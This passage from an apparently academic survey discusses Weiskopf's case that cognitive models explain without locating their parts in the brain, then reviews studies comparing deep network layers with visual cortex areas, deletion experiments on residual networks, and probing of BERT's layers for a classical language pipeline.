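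Love and Gureckis proposed locations for some of SUSTAIN's functions. On their account, the hippocampus builds new clusters of examples, the perirhinal cortex detects whether an item is familiar, and the prefrontal cortex directs storage and retrieval. Weiskopf replies that each of these areas does other things too, and that the proposal does not locate the store of examples itself, which he thinks is probably spread over wide regions of cortex.

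In *fictionalisation*, modellers include a component that they know corresponds to nothing in the system, such as the infinitely fast links in JIM. Hummel and Biederman discussed other ways to synchronise the units and argued that the links were better, so the links aren't a placeholder to be filled in later. Weiskopf notes that distant parts of the brain do synchronise their activity. Something in the brain therefore does the job of the links, but it isn't a set of dedicated high-speed fibres.

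A mechanist could accept reification and fictionalisation more easily than Weiskopf suggests. Physicists ignore friction and still treat a pendulum as a physical mechanism, and the fast links may be a similar simplification. If synchronising distant neurons takes time, a model that includes the delay might predict errors that JIM does not. Functional abstraction is harder for the mechanist to accept, because if a model's divisions cut across the brain's, adding detail won't make them match.

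### Three objections and Weiskopf's replies

Weiskopf considers the objection that these models are immature and will prove to be mechanistic once someone fills in the details. He accepts that this may be true of some. But the missing details may also be functional, in which case adding them would not bring the model closer to describing physical parts.

He develops this reply in the later chapter by distinguishing two ways to improve a model. A psychologist can add detail at the same level, for example by working out what information passes along an arrow or what form it takes. Or one can go down a level and ask how neurons do the work of a box. Only the first fills a gap in the psychological explanation, and psychologists can do it themselves. Going down a level answers a new question. To explain how a signalling molecule reaches the end of a neuron, a biologist may need to know where in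 the cell the ribosomes make it, but not how they make it. How they make it matters for explaining how quickly the neuron can replace molecules it has used up. If an explanation were incomplete whenever a lower level remained unexplained, most explanations in neuroscience would be incomplete too.

This is a good answer to the charge of incompleteness, but it does not show how to choose between two models that predict the same behaviour. On that point, Weiskopf is closer to his opponents than he first appears, because he accepts evidence from any source, including brain scans and the effects of brain damage. He disagrees with them only about what an explanation must contain, insisting that a psychological explanation need not mention the brain.

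Another objection is that a model that doesn't describe the brain's real structure can describe behaviour but not explain it. Weiskopf replies that researchers can manipulate cognitive models and use them to work out what would happen if things were different. For example, they can run ALCOVE on new tasks, change its settings, or damage it and see how its performance declines. However, damaging a program shows only what the model predicts, so researchers must also intervene on people to test the prediction.

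Weiskopf's later chapter has a better example, from Baddeley and Hitch's model of working memory. One component, the *phonological loop*, consists of a short-term store for sounds and silent rehearsal that keeps them there. People find it harder to remember "man, cat, map, cab, can" in order than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen", whereas similarity of meaning makes no difference. In the model, rehearsal also converts written words into sounds. If people have to keep repeating an irrelevant word while they read a list, similar-sounding items should therefore stop causing extra trouble, and they do. Speech in an unfamiliar language also disrupts memory for digits on a screen, even though the listener is trying to ignore it.

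Weiskopf borrows the philosopher John Campbell's term *control variable* for something that people can adjust, like a dial on a machine, to produce large, specific and systematic changes in the outcome. The experiments suggest that the phonological loop is a control variable. They are much stronger evidence that the loop is a real cause than a good fit to existing data would be, and none of them requires knowing where the loop is.

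The last objection is that without localisation, any model could count as true of any brain, because a sufficiently strange mapping would connect the two. Weiskopf calls this a non sequitur and replies that behavioural results can rule out models, as in the debate over whether people store individual examples or averages. Models must also agree with each other and with background knowledge. Researchers can also test claims about processes that have no single location, although the evidence is harder to gather.

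These replies show that a cognitive model can be wrong, but the objection is also about how the model maps onto the brain. Suppose two models pass every behavioural test. If any pattern of brain activity, however contrived, may count as a model's component, someone might find both models in the same brain. Formal results for artificial networks give reason to take this possibility seriously. Weiskopf requires the pattern to be stable and to have the right causes and effects, which excludes a pattern that fits past recordings but stops fitting when circumstances change. He does not say how to recognise a contrived pattern that keeps fitting, so he has only partly answered the objection.

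### Whether attentional gates meet Craver's criteria

Weiskopf also argues that the components of cognitive models satisfy Craver's own criteria for real parts, and he uses attentional gates to show this.

| Criterion | Weiskopf's case for the gates | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stable properties | They stretch or compress the dimensions along which people compare things | Their settings vary with the task, though their role does not |
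| Robustness | Attention affects categorisation, judgements of similarity, and errors about features that people ignored | All three tests are behavioural, and none of them isolates a gate |
| Manipulation | Rewards, distractors and extra task demands change attention | They may also change what people perceive or remember |
| Physiological plausibility | Attention has a normal role in thinking | This is true of attention whether or not it works through gates |

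The recurring problem in the right-hand column is that the evidence is about attention, and Weiskopf applies it to the gates because they represent attention in the model. Attention as a capacity meets the criteria fairly well, but the case for gates as separate components is much weaker. A convincing test would change how much colour counts in people's judgements without changing their memories of the examples, then check whether the judgements shift as the distance formula predicts.

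Weiskopf argues that the criteria are general tests of whether something is real, and that Cummins could accept them for capacities. He does not conclude that gates are parts of a mechanism. He is right about the criteria, since none of them requires a location. If Craver wants real parts to have a location, he needs a fifth criterion.

However, the list excludes some components of cognitive models. The fast links in JIM fail the third and fourth criteria, because nobody could manipulate an infinitely fast fibre and no healthy brain contains one. Synchronised activity, which the links stand for, might pass all four. This suggests that the criteria apply better to what a fictional component stands for than to the component itself.

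### Parts spread over the whole system

Piccinini and Craver do not require every part to have a definite place or a single function. They allow that a structural component may be "so distributed and diffuse as to defy tidy structural description". Stuart Glennan took a similar view in 2005, accepting that the parts of a high-level mental mechanism may be widely distributed. He was discussing models of how listeners recognise the same vowel in different voices, which he counted as mechanistic because they list parts, their arrangement and the causal relations between them.

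Bechtel and Richardson reached a similar conclusion about connectionist networks, in which many simple units pass activity from layer to layer. Such a network may perform a complex function even though no separate parts correspond to the simpler functions one might analyse it into. They still call the network a mechanism, because its behaviour results from its units interacting, and each unit is obviously mechanical. They treat the units as the parts, whereas Glennan holds that something spread over many units or neurons can itself be a part.

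Weiskopf objects that if a part may be a spread-out process or a property of the whole system, the meaning of "mechanism" becomes unclear. In a typical mechanism, the spatial arrangement of the parts matters. A heart cannot beat unless its valves and ventricles are in the right places. But if remembered examples are stored across much of the cortex, the mechanisms of categorisation and many other capacities may each include much of the cortex. It is then hard to say where one mechanism ends and another begins.

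The parts of some economic systems are even harder to locate. A central bank influences commercial banks by setting the rate at which they can borrow, and an economist can explain this without locating the market. Jaakko Kuorikoski, who gives this example, still calls the system a mechanism, but Weiskopf does not.

The disagreement with Bechtel and Richardson is almost entirely about words. Both sides accept that the simpler functions are not carried out by separate parts, that the units interact causally, and that the network model explains something. Weiskopf even accepts that a mechanism may underlie a cognitive model, and denies only that the model describes that mechanism.

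The meaning of "part" matters more for Glennan and for Piccinini and Craver. They may use the word in the wide sense, but then the claim that psychological explanation is mechanistic no longer implies that a function has a location. Piccinini and Craver can still say that a cognitive model leaves out some structure, however scattered. They add that someone with enough time, knowledge and patience could describe even a very diffuse component. That person could complete the sketch in principle, though perhaps not with current methods.

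One question that remains under any definition is whether researchers can identify a distributed part in advance and change it without changing everything else. A part that passes this test has boundaries of a kind, even if they are not spatial. If nothing passes, calling a distributed process a part adds little.

### The debate since 2011

One reader of *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post seeking comments on the original paper before it appeared, objected that a task analysis can explain on its own. The reader cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. According to the reader, their model predicts what people do with about 90 per cent accuracy, which would be a remarkable accident if it captured nothing real. The reader conceded that one could also regard the model as a sketch of a mechanism.

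In 2014 Barrett defended the older view in *Synthese*. Barrett argued that psychologists can have good reason to accept one model over another without any neural details, because models that give the same answers often differ in their side effects. For example, someone can multiply 37 by 98 by adding 37 repeatedly, or by multiplying one digit at a time and adding the results. Both methods give 3,626, but the first takes longer as the multiplier grows, so timing can distinguish them. A machine could use the second method and delay its answers to imitate the first, but an experimenter might still find a task that disrupts the delay and exposes the imitation. This is a good reply to the claim that behaviour can never decide between models, although it does not guarantee that behaviour will always be enough.

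In *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models*, Stinson (2013) compares how psychologists developed models of attention as a filter with how neurobiologists developed models of the sodium channel, which filters ions. If psychological models were mechanism sketches, we would expect psychologists to fill in the physical parts over time. Instead, they refined their models of information processing without adding the entities and activities that a mechanistic model describes.

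Stinson rejects the claim about sketches but still hopes to connect psychology with neuroscience through mechanisms. She proposes *generic mechanisms*, which are real counterparts of abstract types and have causal powers that every instance of the type shares. On this view, a connectionist network can approximate a generic brain mechanism without copying any particular circuit.

*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects instead that neither side settles whether psychologists' explanations *are* mechanism sketches, which is a question about what psychologists do. Piccinini and Craver argue that functional analyses without neural support fail to explain, but this shows at most that psychologists *should* produce sketches. Their critics reply that such analyses do explain, which also leaves open whether psychologists produce sketches.

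The paper then restricts the claim to boxologies and defines a sketch by its author's intentions, so that a psychologist's diagram is a mechanism sketch if the psychologist means its boxes to refer to neural structures. One sign of such intentions would be that psychologists replaced functional terms with neural ones over the years. In later work on attention and memory, Stinson described several cases in which they did not. The paper replies that a psychologist may mean to refer to a neural structure without naming it. But this definition has the awkward result that two psychologists could draw the same diagram on the same evidence and still give different kinds of explanation, because only one of them meant the boxes to refer to neural structures.

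In *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints*, Weiskopf cites evidence that mental functions share much of the brain. One analysis of 135 tasks involving attention, perception, imagery and language found that each task used about six anatomical areas on average. Of the regions on the left side, 93 per cent took part in tasks from more than one category. Two psychological components may therefore depend on nearly the same regions, connected in different ways at different times.

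The psychologist Russell Poldrack has suggested that if brain activity cannot distinguish two supposed mental processes, researchers should reconsider whether they are distinct. When he and his colleagues surveyed brain-imaging studies of mental control, they found that activity during task switching was hard to distinguish from activity during response selection and response inhibition. They took this as a possible sign that task switching is not a separate process. Weiskopf disagrees with revising psychology in this way. He argues that if experiments show that the components of a psychological model are control variables, they are real causes, even if they do not align with the control variables of a model of the brain.

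Weiskopf is right not to treat overlap in brain scans as decisive. Two processes may use different cells within one region, or the same cells in different patterns, and the scans could miss either difference. But if people can change one process without the other, the brain must change differently in the two cases. Poldrack's test is therefore a reason to look more closely at the behavioural evidence for distinguishing the two processes.

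In *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, the most detailed recent re-examination of the sketch argument, Rumana (2025) keeps the argument but applies it much more narrowly. Rumana first adds a missing premise, that two explanations belong to the same kind if they represent the same kind of dependencies in the world. A mechanistic explanation represents events and the objects involved in them, while a functional analysis seems to represent only the events. Piccinini and Craver therefore have to show why the objects cannot be left out.

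Rumana concedes that they often can be. She takes her example from Lawrence Shapiro's criticism of the argument. Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and then asked whether a test number had been on it. They took as long to answer "yes" as to answer "no". If they had stopped searching as soon as they found a match, they would usually have answered "yes" sooner, so Sternberg inferred that they checked the whole list each time. This explains the equal times without referring to neurons. Rumana also accepts that explanations of general types of behaviour can omit the objects, since the same steps may have different physical bases in different people.

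In her version, the sketch argument covers only complete explanations of single pieces of behaviour. An account of everything that made a difference to one participant's response on one trial would have to include the participant's neurons. Rumana thinks the argument may fail even for these explanations, because a functional analysis explains how a person manages to do a task. In Sternberg's experiment, the instructions and the numbers on the list determine which answer is correct, not the participant's brain. A functional analysis has to show how the steps in the participant correspond to the structure of the task, and a description of the mechanism alone does not include that structure.

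This objection works only if tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them. It fails if a task is simply what a mechanism does, or what natural selection shaped it to do. Rumana favours independence but does not claim to have proved it. Her first restriction matters more in practice, because psychologists seldom try to explain everything about one response on one trial. They usually want to know why responses follow a pattern, as Sternberg did, and on Rumana's account they can explain that without saying where in the brain the search happens.

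## Whether the layers of deep networks match the areas of visual cortex

Hummel and Biederman chose what each layer of JIM would do, whereas a deep network has many layers and learns from examples without anyone assigning roles to its layers. Deep networks have nonetheless become the leading models of visual cortex, partly because their early layers tend to resemble early visual areas and their late layers tend to resemble later areas. Neuroscientists have often taken this resemblance as evidence that layers and areas are matching stages of the same process.

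### How researchers compare a layer with an area

Researchers show the same images to a network and to a person or monkey. For each image they note the activity of every unit in one layer, a₁ … aₙ, and the response at one place in the brain. The response may be the firing rate at an electrode, or the blood-oxygen signal in a *voxel*, a small cube of tissue in a functional MRI scan. They then use regression to find the weights that best predict the response r:

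r ≈ b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Researchers fit separate weights for each voxel or electrode and leave the network unchanged. A layer often has more units than there are images, so many sets of weights would fit the recorded responses perfectly. Researchers therefore penalise large weights or compress the layer's activity first, and they score the predictions on images not used for fitting. After repeating this for every layer, they match the area with the layer that best predicts its responses.

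In 2014 Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects could predict the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late area of the *ventral stream*, which runs from V1 to the temporal lobe. Later work, which *STSBench* summarises, found that early layers predict V1 while later layers predict V4 and IT. Güçlü and van Gerven reported a similar gradient in people in 2015. *Brain2GAN* reproduces the gradient by matching each electrode to the layer that best predicts the activity it records.

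*Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* reports a similar order using a different method, which tests whether images that produce similar responses in a layer also do so in a brain region. The order also appeared in the *dorsal stream*, a pathway to the parietal lobe that researchers usually associate with where things are. Since the network had learned to recognise objects, a late layer may resemble a brain area that has a different function.

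The order in which layers match visual areas depends on training as well as architecture. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares networks trained on various tasks. In most of them, the layer that best matched V4 came later than the one that best matched V1. But the same layer best matched both areas in an untrained network and in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points.

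*How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes the stronger conclusion one might draw, that visual areas differ because each, like each successive network layer, is a further step towards a final representation that can identify the object. The networks' ordering of the areas also roughly matches Felleman and Van Essen's anatomical hierarchy.

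### Networks trained on brain responses

If visual areas are steps in one sequence, an accurate model of them might need the same sequence. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, tested this by separating three meanings of "hierarchy":

- In a *compositional* hierarchy, higher areas need more nonlinear steps of computation than lower ones.
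- In an *entailment* hierarchy, the representations in lower areas are necessary steps towards those in higher areas, so a good model of V4 must contain a good model of V1.
- In an *integration* hierarchy, higher areas combine information from larger regions of the image.

St-Yves and colleagues trained networks directly to predict eight people's brain responses in V1 to V4. Each person saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of natural scenes, usually three times each. One network had a single series of layers that served all four areas. The other had four separate branches, each of which learned from only one area. Both designs could have formed all three hierarchies. If one of these hierarchies were necessary for predicting the responses well, the branched network should either have developed it or made worse predictions.

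The shared network predicted 80 per cent of voxels better than AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs. The branched network did about as well as the shared one in V1 to V3, and predicted 68 per cent of V4 voxels better. The branched network had more adjustable weights, but neither design had a clear advantage when the experimenters gave them equal capacity.

St-Yves and colleagues tested for a compositional hierarchy by measuring how much of the accuracy depended on the lower half of the layers. This share should fall from V1 to V4 if V4 needs more steps. They tested for entailment by taking a network trained for one area, freezing it, and fitting new weights to predict another area. If there is entailment, this transfer should work well from V4 to V1 but badly from V1 to V4. Their index α is 1 if transfer fails only from V1 to V4 and 0 if it fails equally in both directions.

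| | AlexNet | Shared network | Branched network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy that depends on the lower layers | About 60% in V1, falling to 30% in V4 | About 60% in V1, falling to 30% in V4 | About 75% in V1 to V3, over 90% in V4 |
| Entailment index α | 1.0 ± 0.2 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| Higher areas combine larger regions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Accurate prediction therefore required neither a compositional nor an entailment hierarchy. St-Yves and colleagues also suggest why networks with a single series of layers show both hierarchies. Units in deeper layers draw on more of the image, and receptive fields grow from V1 to V4. V4 may therefore match a deep layer because its receptive fields are large, and the layer's extra steps of computation may be incidental to the match.

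The result removes one argument for a hierarchy in the brain but does not show that the brain lacks one. Deleting the V1 branch of the branched network would not affect the other branches, but removing V1 from a brain would eliminate activity in V2 to V4, so St-Yves and colleagues don't draw conclusions about anatomy from either network. They think it equally plausible that the four areas serve several independent functions, but the networks' equal accuracy can't favour that idea over the idea that the areas form a sequence. Averaged over each area, the models also captured only 37 to 78 per cent of the variation that any model could have explained.

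Networks with such different designs may do equally well partly because the areas respond similarly to many images. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* (Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues, 2024) used models of eight people's brains to generate responses to 73,000 photographs. Average activity in any two of the areas V1 to V4 was highly correlated, though less so for areas further apart in the hierarchy. The researchers had to search deliberately for images that separated the areas, such as dense green vegetation, which drove V1 and suppressed V4, and a plane against the sky, which did the reverse. A layer that predicts these shared responses will do fairly well in several areas, and small differences can decide which layer predicts an area best.

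### Which networks keep the order

*Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, 2021) compared 29 networks and found that those better at recognising images matched the brain's order less closely. This is evidence against the idea that good vision requires that order. The paper also found that a single path from input to output and broad spatial integration were critical to the match, which fits the explanation that the order comes partly from receptive fields.

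Yang, Gee and Shi, in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, kept the type of architecture the same and varied the training and size. They used transformers for images and brain scans of three people. Their method lets each voxel draw on several layers. If a voxel gives layer l of L the weight ω_l, and its weights add up to 1, its average depth in the network is

d = Σ ω_l (l − 1)/(L − 1)

which is 0 for the first layer and 1 for the last. Yang and colleagues ranked V1 at 0, V2 and V3 at 0.33, a region that responds to scenes at 0.66 and one that responds to bodies at 1. They then fitted a straight line relating d to rank. A slope of 1 would mean that the order of layers matches this ranking from the first layer to the last.

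| Network | What it learns to do | Slope, from smallest version to largest |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 0.11, 0.32, 0.50, 0.53 |
| ImageNet classifier | Name the object in a photograph | 0.39, 0.27 |
| SAM | Outline objects | 0.15, 0.10, 0.08 |
| DINOv2 | Describe images without labels | 0.41, 0.25, 0.16 |
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of an image | 0.32, 0.37, 0.20 |
| MoCo v3 | Recognise altered copies of an image | 0.40, 0.33, 0.30 |

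CLIP is the exception to a general decline, although MAE's slope rises before it falls. CLIP's rise from 0.11 to 0.32 came from training a model of the same size on 14 million images instead of 1.4 million, so its improvement is not simply an effect of model size.

The figures for DINOv2 also show that predictive accuracy reveals little about the order of layers. From the smallest version to the largest, the share of variance explained barely changed, from 0.128 to 0.123, but V1's average depth moved from 0.50 to 0.76, so in the largest version even V1 was predicted mainly from late layers. The exact slopes call for caution because they depend on a simplified ranking of areas and on a method that favours similar layers for neighbouring voxels.

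Further training can also change which visual area a layer matches. After Yang and colleagues trained CLIP on photographs of skin lesions, with only 50 examples of each type, its last layer aligned with V1. They suggest that the network may have begun to use high-level information for a task that depends on fine visual detail.

### Driving a network with brain activity

In most of this work, researchers predict brain activity from network activity. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, instead put brain activity into the network. They argued that if a layer corresponds to V4, replacing its activity with V4 activity from a monkey looking at a car should make the network output "car" without being given the picture.

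To do this, they divided a network at the layer they wanted to test. Let g(x) be that layer's activity for image x, and let h be the calculation that the remaining layers carry out, so that the network's output is h(g(x)). Using one set of images, they learned a matrix W that translates brain activity r into layer activity:

W r ≈ g(x)

They then calculated h(W r) for new images and checked the answer. The procedure resembles activation patching, except that the replacement activity comes from a brain.

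Substituting brain activity for a layer's activity is a stricter test than regression. The substitution works only if the brain activity contains the information that the later layers use, whereas a regression score can reflect any variation that the layer and the area share. Suppose that a layer's activity varies mostly with the brightness of the image and only slightly with the shape of the object. An area that responded only to brightness could share much of that variation, yet the later layers could not use its activity to tell a car from a dog.

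Sexton and Love applied the test to VGG-16, a network trained on photographs, using two sets of human scans and one set of recordings from macaques. In the human data, activity from every area, including V1, drove the network best when fed into late layers. In the monkey data, both V4 and IT matched late layers. Because ordinary regression measures something different, it gave a different result on the same monkey data, with early areas matching early layers as usual.

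Sexton and Love attribute this result to feedback that carries information about the object's category from IT to earlier areas. Most V4 activity could still reflect simple properties of the image, while the smaller part that is useful for recognition comes from IT. They tested this by dividing the monkey recordings into 10-millisecond steps and asking whether past activity in one area helped to predict activity in the other. The earliest prediction ran from V4 to IT for overall firing, but from IT to V4 for information that could drive the network. This fits the late responses that Lamme and Roelfsema found in V1, but such timing does not prove that one area caused the change in the other, since a third could have influenced both.

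Early layers might simply be harder to drive because they need more detailed data. Errors that grow as they pass through later layers are a less likely reason, because Sexton and Love added noise to a layer and found that later layers reduced it. When they replaced the brain data with a summary of each image's pixels, the summary drove the network best through its earliest layers, so the test can pick out an early layer when the data are good enough.

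It is less clear that scans of V1 are good enough. A pixel summary lacks the noise of a brain scan and keeps detail that a scan may blur. Sexton and Love reply that nobody should claim a correspondence from data too poor to support one. This is a good reply, but it means their result is stronger evidence against the claim that V1 matches an early layer than for the claim that V1 works like a late one. V1 activity might also help drive a late layer through simple cues that tend to accompany a category, such as the plain sky behind planes.

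### The case for a correspondence

Defenders of the match between layers and areas can argue that a model of visual cortex should reproduce how the areas depend on one another, as well as predict their responses. In a network with one series of layers, later layers depend on earlier ones, much as V2 to V4 depend on V1. The branched network lacks this dependence.

A hierarchy can also help in building a model. *High-Level Visual Encoding Model Framework with Hierarchical Ventral Stream-Optimized Neural Networks* describes a model that learns first from lower visual areas and then uses what it has learned when it is trained on a higher one. It predicted responses in V4 and LO, a nearby object-responsive region, better than the control models did. Information from lower areas may make a model easier to train without being necessary in the finished model, which would reconcile this result with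 the success of the branched network.

*Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* trains a network to predict the next moment of visual input from the recent past. With little adjustment, the network develops response properties like those of V1 and V2, followed by sensitivity to overall motion like that in MT. This supports the idea that visual areas build on one another, but because the network includes feedback, the areas need not form a one-way sequence.

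The most recent work extends hierarchical models to learning. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) reports that optimising such a model predicts how IT changes after training with objects. Predicting a change is harder than fitting existing responses, so this is better evidence that the models capture something about IT. The study does not test whether each earlier area has its own layer.

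Yang and colleagues argue, more practically, that networks organised like the brain forget less when they learn a new task. After training on skin lesions, CLIP's score for predicting the brain fell from 0.131 to 0.115, while DINOv2's fell from 0.128 to 0.085. But MAE's fell only to 0.117, even though its slope before this training was lower than that of the same-size DINOv2 model (0.32 against 0.41). So something other than the order of the layers must explain at least part of the difference.

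### From a match to a functional role

A layer that predicts an area well contains information similar to the area's, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. However, the area may use that information for something other than what the layer does, or not use it at all. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports that one can read the orientation of a stimulus from activity in macaque areas from V1 through IT, and suggests that different stages may use this information for different computations. A single layer may also predict several areas through different subspaces, so a reliable match need not be one to one.

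Prince, Alvarez and Konkle show in *Representation with a capital ‘R’* that the problem remains even when the layer and the area are fixed. They used two regressions to predict the responses of one person's fusiform face area from a late layer of AlexNet. One could spread its weights over many units, while the other favoured a few units and allowed only positive weights. Both predicted the responses about equally well.

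Prince and colleagues then removed the 1 per cent of units with the largest weights in each regression and tested AlexNet on 1,000 image categories. The two sets of losses had a correlation of only 0.149. With the sparse, positive regression, several of the worst-affected categories contained faces, such as pictures of people playing the trombone. With the other regression, the worst-affected categories included container ships and poles. Two equally accurate matches between the same layer and the same area therefore imply different functional roles.

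Comparing the effects of damage could distinguish them. If a layer and an area play the same role, disabling the relevant units should impair the network in roughly the same way as disabling the area impairs a person or monkey. Damage to the fusiform face area impairs face perception, which favours the sparse regression here, though its predictive accuracy was no reason to prefer it.

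## Whether processing stages coincide with layers in artificial networks

Layers are parts of a network's structure, while stages are steps in its processing, although researchers who match layers with visual areas often treat each layer as one stage. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr to explain this kind of difference, with a cash register as the example. To add two numbers, a register can start with the last digits and carry to the next column when the sum is too large for one digit. These steps are the *algorithm*, and a mechanical till and a phone can both follow them. The wheels or circuits that perform the steps are the *implementation*. In a neural network, the stages likewise belong to the algorithm and the layers to the implementation.

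### One calculation with three layers or one

Newton's method finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly replacing a guess x with the average of x and 2/x. If x is too large, 2/x is too small, so the root lies between them, and repeating the step soon gets very close to it. Starting at 1, the method gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422. The true value is about 1.41421.

An engineer could build a three-step computation as a network of three identical layers that each carry out one step, or as a single layer used three times, with its output fed back in as input. Both networks carry out the same steps, but the first has three layers and the second has one.

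Looped transformers work like the second network. If a block of L layers runs R times, its effective depth is R × L, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains, while the number of stored weights stays the same. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) distinguishes computational depth from parameter depth, which grow together in an ordinary transformer. It also compares two ways of looping that use the same weights and the same amount of computation. With two layers, A and B, each used twice, a network might run A, B, A, B or A, A, B, B. A list of the parts and how many times each runs therefore does not give the order of the steps.

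Deleting any one of the three identical layers leaves two steps of Newton's method, which give 1.4167. The answer is less exact, but the network still works. The reason is easier to see if one writes each layer's output as its input plus a correction:

x + (2/x − x)/2

The three corrections are +0.5, −0.0833 and −0.0025. Layers with *residual connections* also add their outputs to a running sum, as in a transformer's residual stream. If a layer is missing, the next layer receives the sum unchanged and can still use it, because the sum remains a guess at the root.

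Residual connections make it possible for a network to tolerate the deletion of a layer, but do not guarantee it. Suppose that separate layers do the division, the addition and the halving in each step of the root calculation. A layer with a residual connection can halve a number x by adding −x/2, but deleting the last halving layer would give 2.83, twice the right answer. The network with three identical layers tolerates deletion because each layer takes an estimate of the root and outputs a better one.

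### Deletion and reordering in image networks

Residual connections made it practical to train image networks with more than a hundred layers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested how much the layers of such a network depend on each other. Their network had 110 layers in 54 blocks and sorted small photographs into ten categories. Each block computes

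yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

Veit and colleagues deleted one block at a time from a trained residual network, keeping the residual connection around it and not retraining the rest. Most deletions made no noticeable difference to performance. In a 15-layer version of VGG, an older design without residual connections, deleting any layer reduced performance to chance.

They then deleted several blocks at once. The error rate rose smoothly with the number of blocks deleted, and was still only about 20 per cent with ten gone. It also rose smoothly when they swapped pairs of blocks, so that some late blocks ran before early ones. If each block built a new kind of representation from the previous block's output, even a few swaps should have raised the error rate sharply.

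Veit and colleagues explained this by writing out the sum. With two blocks, the output is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

One can read a residual network as a collection of paths, each passing through some blocks and skipping the others. A network of 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴ paths, more than 95 per cent of which pass through between 19 and 35 blocks. Deleting a block leaves half of the paths intact, whereas deleting a layer from VGG breaks its only path. On this account, the network resembles an *ensemble*, a group of shallower networks whose results are combined, so losing some members does little harm.

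Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, thought that this left something unexplained, namely how a block can work properly when its input has changed. They proposed that residual networks perform *iterative refinement*. The first block in a group makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the following blocks improve the estimate without replacing those features by new ones. If aᵢᵏ is the activity of unit i after block k, and Aᵢ is the value that it approaches, the average error over many images should be zero:

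E[aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ] = 0

Greff and colleagues tested this on a 50-layer residual network with 5,000 photographs. The average error was close to zero in three of the network's four groups of blocks, and the spread of the errors fell from block to block in every group. The falling spread is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a running sum of small random changes also tends to approach its final value as fewer changes remain.

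The groups of blocks meet where the network changes the dimensions of its representation, usually by shrinking the image and adding more channels. Greff and colleagues expected features to become more abstract at these points and to stay at the same level within each group. This fits the deletion experiments, in which removing the blocks that shrink the image hurt performance more than removing other blocks. Stages would then coincide with groups of blocks instead of single layers.

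The ensemble and refinement accounts differ in how much the blocks should depend on each other. Skipping the first layer of the Newton network gives the second layer an input of 1 instead of 1.5, so it adds 0.5 instead of subtracting 0.0833. In an ensemble of independent members, each would contribute much the same whichever others were missing. Measuring only the final error after a deletion cannot distinguish the two accounts. Neither account implies that a network needs great depth. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes earlier work in which a much shallower but wider residual network outperformed a very deep, thin one.

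### The order of language analysis in BERT

Before neural networks became standard, language software usually worked as a pipeline. One program labelled the parts of speech, another analysed the grammar, and later ones identified names, determined who did what to whom, and found which expressions referred to the same thing (*coreference*). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for this order in the layers of BERT, a transformer trained largely to fill in missing words.

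They used *probes*, small classifiers that learn to predict a label, such as "noun", from the network's activity while its own weights stay fixed. For each task, they trained one probe on the input to the first layer, another on that input plus the first layer's output, and so on. If Δ(l) is the gain in the probe's score from adding layer l, the *expected layer* for the task is

E = Σ l·Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

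Suppose a probe scores 60 with no layers, then 70, 85 and 90 as the first, second and third layers are added. The gains are 10, 15 and 5, so the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×15 + 3×5)/30, or about 1.8.

On average, BERT's layers followed the classical order, from parts of speech through grammar and semantic roles to coreference. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, whereas information about meaning was often spread over nearly the whole network. Individual sentences often departed from the order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", for example, Toronto's role was identified before the name was correctly classified, the reverse of the classical order. Probes on the early layers labelled Toronto as a city, and the label changed to an organisation (the sports team) only after later probes had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked".

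Tenney and colleagues also let a probe draw on all the layers at once and measured which ones it weighted most. The tasks appeared in a similar order but at different layers. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the largest gains usually came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They suggest that early layers are enough for easy examples, which a probe can guess from superficial cues. They warn that a probe can show that information is present but not how the network uses it.

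Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced these results but questioned the interpretation. For several tasks, the expected layer rose with the distance between the words involved, so a task might appear late because its examples span more words than those of other tasks. When they compared examples with similar spans, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than names in every range. But dependencies spanning nine words or more appeared to come later than names spanning three to five.

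Varying the mixture of lengths could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks. The data therefore rule out most of the 5,040 possible orders, but they don't support a single pipeline, and length is only one of the factors that might change the ranking. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) went further in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, concluding that a pipeline-like separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". They used a probe that also accounts for a word's position, the round of training and the random starting point, and found stronger regularities than those that follow depth. They accept that BERT's structure reflects language, but doubt that layers alone are the best way to explain it.

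### Four proposed stages in language models

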